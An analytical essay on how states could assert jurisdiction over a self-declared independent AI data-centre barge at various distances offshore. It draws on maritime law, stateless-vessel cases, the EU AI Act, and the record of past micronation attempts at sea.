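Within 200 nautical miles of a coast, the coastal state could board and remove a self-declared independent data centre that stayed in one place. Farther out, any navy could board it if it floated without a valid flag, though governments and lawyers disagree about what the navy could do next. At any distance, states could act against the people who own, staff and supply the data centre, and against its sales. Declaring independence would remove none of these powers, and the owners would lose the one government that might have objected on their behalf.

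### One barge at four distances

Del Complex imagined a barge with 10,000 AI chips. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, valued the chips at $500 million. Such a barge would be in the territorial sea at 8 nm from the coast, in both the contiguous zone and the EEZ at 14 nm, in the EEZ alone at 150 nm, and on the high seas at 250 nm.

At each distance, the barge can be fixed in place with permanent moorings and no flag, afloat and registered in a foreign state as a ship, or afloat with no registration that any state accepts.

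A barge flying the flag of its own new country has the third status. *The True Obstacle to the Autonomy of Seasteads* (Balloun, 2010) traces this rule to a 1948 British case about a ship carrying Jewish immigrants to Palestine.

| Distance | Barge | Who may board | Who may remove it | Who may regulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 nm | Fixed | Coastal state | Coastal state | Coastal state |
| 8 nm | Registered | Coastal state, since the barge is not in passage | Coastal state | Coastal state and flag state |
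| 8 nm | Unregistered | Coastal state | Coastal state | Coastal state |
| 14 nm | Fixed | Coastal state | Coastal state | Coastal state |
| 14 nm | Registered | Flag state; coastal state for border, resource and pollution checks | Flag state; coastal state if the barge counts as an installation | Flag state; coastal state if the barge counts as an installation |
| 14 nm | Unregistered | Any state's warship, to check nationality | Coastal state if the barge counts as an installation; otherwise disputed | Coastal state if the barge counts as an installation; otherwise disputed |
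| 150 nm | Fixed | Coastal state | Coastal state | Coastal state |
| 150 nm | Registered | As at 14 nm, without the border checks | As at 14 nm | As at 14 nm |
| 150 nm | Unregistered | As at 14 nm | As at 14 nm | As at 14 nm |
| 250 nm | Fixed | The state that deployed it, by inference; coastal state if it stands on that state's continental shelf | The same | The same |
| 250 nm | Registered | Flag state | Flag state | Flag state |
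| 250 nm | Unregistered | Any state's warship, to check nationality | Disputed | Disputed |

The table leaves out special cases such as piracy. It also leaves out each state's power over its own nationals and market, which applies in every row.

### Inside 200 nm

At 8 nm the owners have only one government to satisfy, because warships may not board a vessel in another country's territorial sea. This makes the territorial sea the safest place for a barge whose coastal state wants it there. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, recommends sites in territorial waters to governments because AI clusters there would stay "physically and legally under national jurisdiction".

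A fixed barge 14 nautical miles offshore is an installation with an economic purpose, so article 60 puts it under the coastal state's exclusive jurisdiction. The article's list of laws does not mention computing, and Lott (2025), in *Conventional Jurisdictional Approaches to Protecting Submarine Cables and Pipelines*, finds the scope of the power somewhat unclear. But he cites a standard commentary on the treaty, according to which the list is incomplete and the coastal state may also apply its criminal law. According to a leading textbook, the article covers both making and enforcing laws, for foreigners as well as nationals. The coastal state could therefore very probably apply its AI rules on board.

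The coastal state has less power over the boats that serve the barge. According to the same commentary, it cannot extend these rules to foreign-flagged supply ships calling at an installation. Lott thinks it might be able to if the ship is doing support work for the structure.

A registered barge at 14 nm is harder for the coastal state to deal with. If it sits at anchor for years, the state can argue that it has become an installation. If it keeps moving, its power source may matter, because the coastal state has rights over energy from the water and wind in its EEZ but not over electricity from a diesel generator. A diesel-powered barge that cruised slowly around the EEZ under a foreign flag would have the best case for being left alone.

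The law is almost the same at 150 nautical miles, except that the coastal state can no longer carry out border checks. A patrol ship travelling at 15 knots needs ten hours to get there.

### On the high seas

McDonough Monroy wrote his legal analysis in response to Del Complex's announcement. He argues that the state that registers or deploys the platform has exclusive jurisdiction over it, whether it is a ship or an artificial island. If there is no such state, the platform is stateless and every state may enforce its laws there.

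His support for the rule about artificial islands is weak. He infers it from articles 208 and 214 of UNCLOS, but these concern pollution from structures that a coastal state controls near its own shores. Article 209 would be stronger support. It deals with pollution from seabed mining beyond national jurisdiction, and requires states to control installations that are on their register or operate under their authority. Because data centres don't mine the seabed, it still supports the rule only by analogy.

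He also calls the extended continental shelf a "non-issue" for floating islands. That is right for a drifting barge, but if the barge were moored to a shelf that reached past 200 nautical miles, the coastal state could argue that the moorings made it an installation on the shelf.

An unregistered barge at 250 nm may be harder to board lawfully if it is fixed to the seabed, because article 110 lets warships board ships and does not mention structures. Balloun, who wrote as a law student, found a similar distinction in US maritime jurisdiction, which generally covers "vessels" but not structures permanently attached to the seabed. Vessels include almost anything that can carry people or goods on water, even without an engine.

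In 2013 the US Supreme Court narrowed the definition of a vessel in *Lozman v. Riviera Beach*, holding that a floating home was not one because nobody would reasonably think it was designed for transport. A barge full of servers might also avoid being classed as a vessel under this ruling, but its owners would then lose the freedoms that ships have.

### May every state enforce its laws on a stateless barge?

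The analysis is weakest at its last step, where McDonough Monroy writes that statelessness would "undoubtedly trigger a situation of universal jurisdiction". This conflates three different powers. Article 110 grants the power to board the barge to check its nationality, but not the power to apply a state's laws to what people do on it, or the power to seize it or arrest them.

In December 2026, Spanish commandos on an EU naval mission slid down ropes from a helicopter onto the *Soufia 1*, an oil tanker about 70 nautical miles off Oman, according to ABC News' *EU naval force boards vessel in the Indian Ocean* (2026). They suspected it belonged to Russia's "shadow fleet", the ageing tankers that carry oil in defiance of sanctions. They photographed its papers, confirmed that it had no valid flag and let it continue its voyage.

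gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) reports the mission's view that what it had learned could help the authorities at the tanker's destination to act. A data barge has no destination, so a government would have to put that pressure on its supply ships instead.

Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, describes two theories of what a country may do after boarding a stateless vessel. Under the "Any State" theory, any country may exercise jurisdiction over the vessel. Under the "Nexus State" theory, the country needs a connection to the vessel, such as the nationality of its crew or owner.

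American courts support the first theory. The Ninth Circuit (1995), a federal appeals court, repeated an earlier description of stateless vessels as "international pariahs" that expose themselves to every nation's jurisdiction. Another appeals court gave a fuller argument in *United States v Aybar-Ulloa* (summarised in the CML CMI Database). The defendant, who had carried cocaine on a stateless vessel, argued that UNCLOS provides for arrests on pirate ships but not on stateless ones. The court replied that a pirate ship can keep its nationality, so the treaty had to make an exception to the flag state's exclusive rights. It said stateless vessels need no such exception because they have no flag state.

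This is a good answer to the argument from silence, but it leaves open whether a state needs a rule permitting it to act. In *Why Do Nations Voluntarily Limit Their Jurisdictional Reach Over Stateless Vessels*, Norris, a retired US Coast Guard captain, argues that it does not. Norris relies on the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which an international court held that states are generally free to do what no rule forbids. The Ninth Circuit used the same principle in *USA v. Marin* (2024), which concerned a speedboat that the Coast Guard had stopped about 655 nautical miles west of the Galápagos.

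Most international lawyers seem to disagree. Coventry, in *Seizing stateless smuggling vessels on the Mediterranean High Seas*, reports that under the more common view a state needs a specific rule allowing seizure, as there is for piracy, and often a link to the offence. The treaty's history supports this view. In 1955 J.P.A. François proposed letting warships board ships they suspected of having no nationality. His colleagues at the International Law Commission refused because they feared that states would start policing the high seas. Governments accepted a right to board in the 1970s, but Coventry finds no evidence that they considered any power beyond that.

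Even Norris quotes a UN manual for prosecutors which says that state practice offers "no settled answer". McDonough Monroy's "undoubtedly" is therefore wrong.

States have been moving towards the American view in practice, at least for some kinds of ship. Between 2015 and 2020 an earlier EU mission seized and destroyed hundreds of migrant smugglers' boats in the Mediterranean. Coventry argues that this helped create a new power to seize vessels, though only under a treaty on migrant smuggling. In April 2025 Estonia held a tanker called the *Kiwala* for two weeks, until its operators corrected 40 deficiencies. That December the United States seized another tanker, the *Skipper*, after Guyana denied having registered it, as Just Security recounts. India has seized tankers on similar grounds, according to the National Maritime Foundation, an Indian think tank.

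All these cases involved smuggling or oil shipments. A government that wanted to use the same powers against the barge would first need a law that applied to it. The American drug statute expressly covers stateless vessels. Without similar wording in an AI law, a court might find that the legislature had not extended the law to the barge, as the English judge did in Roy Bates's case in 1968.

A European government would also have to consider human rights. As Coventry explains, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Medvedyev v. France* (2010) that a diplomatic note from Cambodia did not give France a sufficient legal basis for its navy's detention of the crew of a Cambodian-flagged ship suspected of carrying drugs. People detained by a European navy on an unregistered barge could bring a similar case themselves.

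If the barge's owners were American, the United States would have a strong case for seizing it under a suitable law. A state with no connection to the barge would have a doubtful legal case for seizing it, but little reason to fear a protest.

### Owners, crew and suppliers

A government that can act against the owners has less need to use its navy. The nationality principle in international law lets a state make rules for its own citizens and companies wherever they are. If a Delaware company owned the barge, the United States could require it to report its training runs or stop them, whether the barge was 8 or 250 nautical miles offshore. If some of the engineers were French, France could make it an offence for them to work there.

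Britain's law against pirate radio, which targeted crews and suppliers instead of ships, would be a useful model for states. A similar law for offshore AI data centres could cover the supply of replacement chips, repairs, data links and fuel.

Fuel alone would make the barge dependent on the shore. The chips draw about 7 megawatts, and a diesel generator burns roughly 200 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so the barge would need about 34 tonnes a day, or 1,000 tonnes a month. That fuel has to come from a port, on a ship registered in some country. A state can also stop the project before it leaves land, as Thai officials tried to do when they ordered the Phuket boatyard to stop work.

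Other businesses on land would have their own reasons to refuse. A bank is unlikely to accept $500 million of chips as security for a loan if a navy might seize them. Insurers turned down the *Satoshi* even though it had a flag and a government that liked the project. US export controls would also give the US government a say in whether the barge could get American-designed chips.

The owners could try to cut these ties by giving up their citizenship and incorporating the company under the barge's own law. But a company incorporated only in an unrecognised country would struggle to open a bank account or enforce a contract. Its owners would need another country's passport to go ashore, and that country would then have the same power over them. Alexander Achenbach tried to use his Sealand citizenship to give up his German one, but failed.

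### Selling to customers in Europe

States can also regulate what comes into their markets. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. A provider from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there before it offers such a model, and can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also covers AI systems outside the EU if people use their output in the EU.

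The barge could train a model large enough to fall under the act's stricter rules. As adopted in 2024, the act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If each chip performed 400 trillion calculations a second in practice, a reasonable figure for the chips Del Complex named, all 10,000 together would do 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and pass the threshold in about 29 days. If the company then sold the model in the EU, it would have to assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and take cybersecurity measures, even if it had done all the training 250 nm from land.

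The act applies to companies that supply a model in Europe, so a company that trained a model on the barge and never offered it there would mostly escape the act. This leaves a gap for secret or purely internal projects, but the gap is much less useful to a business that needs customers.

A state may also claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct that seriously affects its territory or threatens its basic interests. A barge that helped someone attack a power grid might well meet either test. But courts do not always accept such claims. Lott describes the *Eagle S*, a tanker whose anchor cut cables between Finland and Estonia in December 2024. Finland prosecuted the captain and two officers. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the charges because the damage had not affected Finland severely enough for its criminal law to apply.

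### Claiming jurisdiction and having control

A government can claim authority over the barge without being able to enforce it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for data centres on land. The country where a facility stands, the country where its operator has its headquarters and the countries whose citizens' data it holds may all claim authority over it. Whether each can obtain data or restrict computing depends on its enforcement powers, the company's cooperation and the agreements between the governments.

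Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, which they used as a rough measure of computing capacity. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of the value. Many governments had described local data centres as a way to gain digital sovereignty, but many of these projects still left a foreign government with what Richardson and colleagues call a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for making demands of the operator.

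The study then estimates how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim in this way. About 54% is on American soil, and US companies operate about 48% of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The 76% is rough because the study does not identify an operator for 36% of the investment value, its data end in 2024, and Chinese projects are probably under-reported. The 54% comes from a count of hyperscale (very large) data centres, so it may not hold for computing in general.

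The figure also measures possible claims, not successful orders. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would usually have to negotiate with the host country before using these claims. French law, for example, might forbid a company in France to comply with an American order.

An independent barge would have no host government to negotiate with or to protect it. Moving to sea would therefore free it from the law of one place but could give its owners' home state more power over it. The home state would still need to reach the owners, their money or their suppliers. If these were all in a country that refused to cooperate, the home state's orders would achieve little unless it sent a warship. The owners would then be relying on that country's protection.

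### The price of protection

Wherever the data centre is, its owners can either accept the law of a flag or host state in return for its protection, or declare independence and give up both. Balloun warned the Seasteading Institute in 2010 that governments can in practice search and seize an unregistered vessel "with impunity".

The best way around this is to find a state that offers protection and asks for little in return. McDonough Monroy suggests that Del Complex would do better to register its barges in a country that sympathises with its aims, or to operate them from one. A small state might register the barge for a fee, pass no AI laws and ignore complaints from the US and the EU.

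The law gives this plan considerable support. More than 70% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage is on open registries. In the *Saiga* case of 1999, Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise a tanker's registration in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines because the ship had no genuine link to that country. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this, holding that a state which suspects poor control of a ship may report the matter to the flag state but may not refuse to recognise the flag.

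Some registries already shelter ships that other governments want to stop. *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) describes how Gabon let a company in the United Arab Emirates run its registry. By 2024 the registry was the world's fastest-growing by tonnage because of the shadow fleet. The EU and Britain sanctioned the company in July 2025, but the company apparently carried on as before.

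But this protection can disappear quickly. Several large registries have removed shadow-fleet tankers, or refused to register them, after requests from the governments imposing sanctions. Comoros took its registry back from private operators. A flag state can also keep a ship registered but let others board it, which a commentator in The Maritime Executive says is common among flags of convenience.

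A small state may have little reason to resist pressure from a large government. About 50 ageing tankers joined the Cook Islands registry in 2024, yet the country expected only NZ$66,000 a year from the registry. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho notes that this would barely cover the legal fees for one lawsuit. The owners of a $500 million barge could offer much more, but a large government could outbid them or threaten the small state's banks and trade.

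He also argues that governments may sometimes refuse to accept a flag state's exclusive authority. His test is whether that state is willing to control its ships, not whether it is able to. He accepts that the registration would remain valid, and he wants governments to gather evidence and talk to the flag state first. The argument is new and needs a narrow reading of the *Saiga* judgment. If courts accepted it, a state that knowingly sheltered a dangerous AI project might be unable to keep other navies away. But his examples involve ships that break widely accepted safety and pollution rules, and no comparable international rules exist for training AI.

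A powerful protector would be more useful than a permissive one. In May 2025 Estonian forces ordered a tanker, the *Jaguar*, into Estonian waters because they suspected it had no nationality. The crew refused, Russia sent a fighter jet, and the Estonians escorted the tanker to Russian waters without boarding it. The United States later seized the *Marinera*, which Russia said it had allowed to fly the Russian flag since late December 2025. Addleshaw Goddard describes Moscow's response to that seizure as muted. Russia chose which ship to risk a confrontation over, and the owners had no right to insist that it protect them.

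A barge under a permissive flag could escape a particular AI law, provided that the law did not reach its owners through their nationality or the markets they needed to sell in. That would be enough for some people, but the flag state could still tax the barge, inspect it, pass its own AI law or strike it off the register. The owners would be no more independent of that state than the Bajau Laut were of their coastal lords.

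The operators might also have little reason to be at sea. A permissive state could offer them the same freedom from AI rules on land, along with mains electricity and a site that no foreign navy may lawfully enter.

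## How far can these cases predict what would happen?

The past cases suggest that any government would be unlikely to recognise an independent data centre at sea. They are weaker evidence that a state would remove one, because Sealand has survived and several other projects sank or ran out of food before any state had to act. They provide almost no evidence about how a state would treat a platform whose owners drew no attention to it.

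### Ten attempts at a country

Between 1962 and 1972, at least ten groups set out to found a country on a structure or artificial island at sea. Menefee's *Republics of the Reefs* describes two that chose the Cortes Bank, a shallow area about 110 miles west of San Diego. The founders of Abalonia planned a tax-free plant for processing abalone and lobster. To create their first piece of land, they towed out a concrete troopship to sink in two fathoms of water, but a mooring line broke and the ship dragged into deeper water. The promoters of Taluga wanted to spend more than $13 million building an island of Mexican rock, and said they would treat any interference as piracy. They stopped after the US Army Corps of Engineers sent them a letter.

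| Project | Began | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis, Isle of Gold (Florida) | 1962 | US courts |
| Grand Capri Republic (Florida) | About 1964 | US courts |
| New Atlantis (Jamaica) | 1964 | A storm |
| Abalonia (California) | Mid-1960s | Rough seas |
| Taluga (California) | 1966 | A letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers |
| Sealand (England) | 1967 | Still in place |
| Shivering Sands (England) | 1968 | Lack of food |
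| Rose Island (Italy) | 1968 | Demolition by Italy |
| Werner Stiefel's ship (Bahamas) | 1968 | A storm |
| Minerva (South Pacific) | 1972 | Annexation by Tonga |

No state recognised any of the ten projects. A US government geographer whom Menefee quotes thought New Atlantis had come closest, because President Lyndon Johnson sent Leicester Hemingway a note thanking him for a stamp in Johnson's honour. States ended five of the projects, and four ended because of the sea or hunger.

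The list leaves out claims to natural land, such as Greenpeace's on Rockall and the "Kingdom of Humanity" that an American, Morton Meads, claimed in the Spratly Islands. It also leaves out Del Complex's barge, which was fictional, and projects such as the cabin off Phuket, whose owners did not declare a country.

### What can zero out of ten establish?

Suppose that every attempt had the same chance *p* of winning recognition and that no attempt affected another. The chance that all *n* attempts would fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

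(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all ten attempts failed, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 26%. At any higher rate, ten failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. A rate of one in five is still compatible with the record, since it would produce ten straight failures about 11% of the time.

Doctors face the same problem when they estimate the risk of an operation that has not yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/*n* as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk, where *n* is the number of cases, but only when there are more than 30. With ten cases, the formula would give 30%.

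The 26% is an upper limit, not a best guess. A best guess must combine the ten failures with what one believed beforehand. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show how much that starting belief matters in small samples by comparing several standard assumptions that statisticians use to appear neutral. After ten failures, the 95% upper value ranges from almost zero to 24%, depending on the assumption. They recommend using all available knowledge instead of pretending to have none.

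In this case people already know that governments have little to gain from recognising a private platform, and that micronations on land have done no better. According to Mises Wire's *Micronations in International Law*, Hobbs and Williams counted about 135 territorial micronations in a 2022 book, and none had become a recognised state. Putting 135 into the formula lowers the bound to about 2%.

That figure looks more precise than it is. Many of the 135 were jokes, protests or art projects whose founders never seriously sought recognition. The list would also have left out any micronation that became a state. The chance of recognition is probably closer to 2% than to 26%, but what governments want is better evidence for that than this count.

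### One decade and a few linked projects

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, points out that the formula works only if the cases are independent and all have the same chance of success. These ten cases meet neither condition.

The ten cases are not fully independent. Atlantis and Grand Capri claimed the same Florida reefs and lost in the same lawsuit. Menefee thinks the promoters of Abalonia and Taluga probably knew of that lawsuit and were waiting for its result, so one American ruling may have settled four of the ten cases. The men on Shivering Sands had worked for Roy Bates on Sealand. Michael Oliver, the founder of Minerva, had looked into building a sea city beside an old British anti-aircraft tower. If the four American projects count as one case and the two British forts as another, six cases remain and the upper bound rises to 39%.

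Menefee explained that the 1958 conventions encouraged people to exploit the sea's resources, but courts and governments took until the 1970s to work out how much control coastal states had. Founders took advantage of the delay. He doubted that anyone would try again without a change in the law, in how states behave or in ocean technology.

The law has since given coastal states control over building within 200 nautical miles of their coasts, where all ten sites were. The old cases therefore make autonomy look easier than it would be for a barge moored in a state's exclusive economic zone. There is no precedent for a barge on the high seas beyond that zone, because none of the ten groups went that far out.

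### Counting the projects that states left alone

Recognition may be the wrong test, since a data centre could operate without United Nations membership. Its owners might be content if every government ignored them, as Britain has mostly ignored Sealand.

Only five of the ten projects got far enough to test how states respond: the two in Florida, Rose Island, Sealand and Minerva. Each had built something at sea, so a government had to decide what to do about it. REM Island and the cabin off Phuket also belong in this group because they stood outside territorial waters, though neither claimed to be a country. States acted against six of these seven and left Sealand alone.

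Sealand is the only one of the seven cases that was left alone, a rate of 14%. The sample is so small that the 95% upper bound is 52%, so this one case changes the estimate a great deal. Both the record and governments' motives suggest that recognition is unlikely. The chance of being left alone could be anywhere from very small to about even.

The reasons behind each decision are more useful for prediction than the rate. British officials left Bates in place because removing him seemed likely to cause more trouble than letting him stay. A data centre could expect the same treatment only if officials reached the same judgement about it.

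A government that leaves a project alone can also change its mind once it sees people building, as the United States and Tonga did. In November 1962, the US State Department told the Atlantis company that its reefs were outside American jurisdiction and open to all nations. Within about three years, the government was in court to stop anyone building there. Tonga's king at first denied having any claim to the Minerva Reefs, although he refused to accept anyone else's, according to a 1973 law-review article that Menefee cites. The article supports the recollection on Flags of the World that the founders asked him whether he claimed the reefs and he said no.

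### More money, and a product that can escape

The founders of Minerva said they had spent more than $200,000, or roughly $1.5 million in today's money. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of a cluster of about 10,000 H100 chips, the number Del Complex imagined, at between $100 million and $1 billion. Some earlier founders had plans on that scale but never had the money. The Atlantis company budgeted $250 million but spent about $50,000, and a hurricane destroyed three of its four buildings.

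The record therefore contains no well-funded attempt. Such a project would have the money for a stronger hull, good lawyers and lobbyists in several capitals. It might also have investors whose governments would protest if a state seized it.

None of the ten had a powerful state behind it. When asked about Minerva in 1972, the US government replied that its official position was "we have no position". Mises Wire argues that American recognition could rescue some micronations, at least where no important US ally would object. Menefee thought future sea republics might be "catspaws" for states with ulterior motives. A data centre backed by a powerful state would be much harder to remove, but it would have to keep that state happy.

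The largest difference is that a data centre's owners could copy its main product, a trained AI model, to another country before the navy arrives. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it would take about four and a half hours over a link of one gigabit a second, compared with almost four years over HavenCo's old satellite link.

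When Thailand seized the cabin, Ocean Builders lost what it had built. If a state seized a barge the day after its owners had copied the model, it would get the chips, but the model could be running elsewhere. The owners would still need computers on land to run it, and the state with power over those computers could shut them down. But that state might be unwilling to help, and copies could spread to many places. For a government worried about a dangerous model, removing the platform would succeed only if it happened before the model was copied.

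A seizure would do more damage before training is complete. The owners could save unfinished versions of the model along the way, but they would need another large cluster to continue training.

### More reason to act, and a supply line to cut

The same features would give governments more reason to act. Officials would probably worry about a model powerful enough to be worth training at sea, beyond the reach of AI law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* even proposes AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. A government that thought about AI in those terms would find it hard to shelve the matter as the British Cabinet Office did in 1968.

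States have acted on much vaguer fears. The trial judge in the Florida case worried that islands outside American control could support "even an alien missile base", although the founders planned casinos and a stamp department.

A large platform would also be easy to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks big data centres on land through satellite images and permits. A barge at sea would need no building permit, but it would stand out against empty water. If it burned diesel, a fuel ship would have to visit regularly.

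Because an offshore data centre depends on new chips, a state could also weaken it slowly by blocking deliveries. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A barge that kept its original 10,000 chips would therefore fall behind even if every one of them still worked. Sealand has survived for decades with a few caretakers and an ageing deck, but a data centre that went that long without new chips would be worthless.

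On balance, these differences make a platform harder for states to ignore and easier to cut off from supplies. They make it harder to stop completely only if its owners can finish a model and move it off the platform before a state intervenes.

### Could a state act before training finished?

Thailand removed the cabin ten days after its navy's first flight. Tonga's king issued his proclamation about five months after Minerva's declaration. Taluga drew the quickest response. Its lawyers posted their notice of intent on 23 November 1966, and on 29 November the Corps of Engineers replied that building there without permission was illegal and enclosed a booklet about permits.

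Training a leading model takes longer than any of these. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a developer could wait and start with better chips and methods. It expects leading developers to reach that limit around May 2027, with a likely range from August 2025 to September 2029. On the central trend, a run starting at the end of 2026 would last about seven and a half months.

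A government that reacted as quickly as Tonga would therefore still arrive before such a run ended, if it began to react when the run started. That is a large assumption, because the couple off Phuket had lived in their cabin for ten weeks before the navy went looking for it. A barge with 10,000 chips could train a model past the EU's threshold for "systemic risk" in about 29 days, so a smaller model could be finished before anyone had decided what to do.

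The final training run is also only part of the work. Companies first run experiments, generate training data and train models that they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Doing all of this at sea would keep the barge exposed for much longer than one run would. The owners could do the early work on land and use the barge only for the final run, but a government could then reach the people and records on land.

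These response times come only from cases in which a state chose to act. The Bates family has occupied Sealand since 1967, and Britain has not removed them.

### A flawed idea, or too small and too early?

Whether better-funded projects would do better depends on why the earlier ones failed. Raymond Craib, the historian of Minerva, thinks the idea itself is part of the problem. In his book *Adventure Capitalism*, quoted in Cleveland Review of Books' *Elite Escape*, he calls a free private city an exclusive country club "in someone else's country". The founders look for empty space, but other people already live in or use the places they choose, and those people suffer the consequences.

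Craib's strongest evidence comes from the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, where Oliver went after the Minerva project. In *Think twice before founding that free-market utopia, researcher warns* (Nutt, 2022), Craib says that outsiders funded and armed a secessionist rebellion there, hoping to get a libertarian community and free-trade zone. The rebellion ended with more than 2,000 arrests, according to Reason's *The Quest for a Libertarian Island Paradise*. Craib adds that elsewhere the mere prospect of such a scheme distressed people, because they feared losing their land.

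Craib also notes that many of the newer projects rely on alliances with existing governments, the order their supporters want to escape. Reason replies that this is not hypocrisy, since everyone has to deal with some government. It also rejects his objection that not everyone can afford to leave, arguing that building places to go can still have value. Both replies are fair defences of the attempt, but for predicting what would happen, the first concedes Craib's point that the founders need states to cooperate.

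Harm to local people explains the opposition in Tahiti well and the opposition to Minerva in part. Tongans caught lobster on the Minerva reefs and feared pollution, although Oliver said they would be welcome to keep fishing. Such harm does not explain the removal of the cabin off Phuket, which barely harmed its neighbours. A barge 250 nautical miles out would have no neighbours, though people far away could suffer if someone used its model for cyberattacks. Craib's point about dependence applies better to data centres. HavenCo needed banks and a network link, the *Satoshi* needed an insurer, and a data centre would need chips and fuel as well.

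Seasteaders can answer that the early ventures were too small and came too soon. Lack of money kept the Seasteading Institute out of the open ocean. Four of the ten would-be countries failed because of weather or hunger, and better engineering and more money might have saved them. Menefee gives this argument some support, with the view that a major advance in ocean technology could revive the idea.

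But states and insurers have not so far been more tolerant of larger projects. The Thai navy was more worried about the next 20 cabins than about the first, politicians rejected the much bigger island proposed for Tahiti, and insurers refused to cover the *Satoshi*. A well-funded barge might survive storms like those that ended New Atlantis, but it would need more from people on land than any of these projects did. Craib's account of dependence is therefore the better guide for a data centre, although no one has yet tried with enough money to show how much difference it could make.

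### Platforms that make no claim

Almost everything known about these projects comes from founders who wanted attention, or from the newspapers and courts that dealt with them afterwards. Micronations declare themselves by definition, so a survey such as *Micronations* cannot include a group that acted autonomously without announcing it. If such groups exist and states have left them alone, then states leave platforms alone more often than one time in seven, but these cases cannot show how much more often.

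Officials left the cabin off Phuket alone until they found a video about it online. A large data centre could not go unnoticed in the same way, but its owners might not need to hide it. They could register the barge, pay their taxes and truthfully describe it as a computing business, while breaking one rule about what they trained. An inspector on board could not tell which model the chips were training by looking at them. Such a platform would be more like the ships that carry sanctioned oil under false or doubtful papers than like Minerva or Sealand. Governments have caught some of those ships, but many have kept trading.
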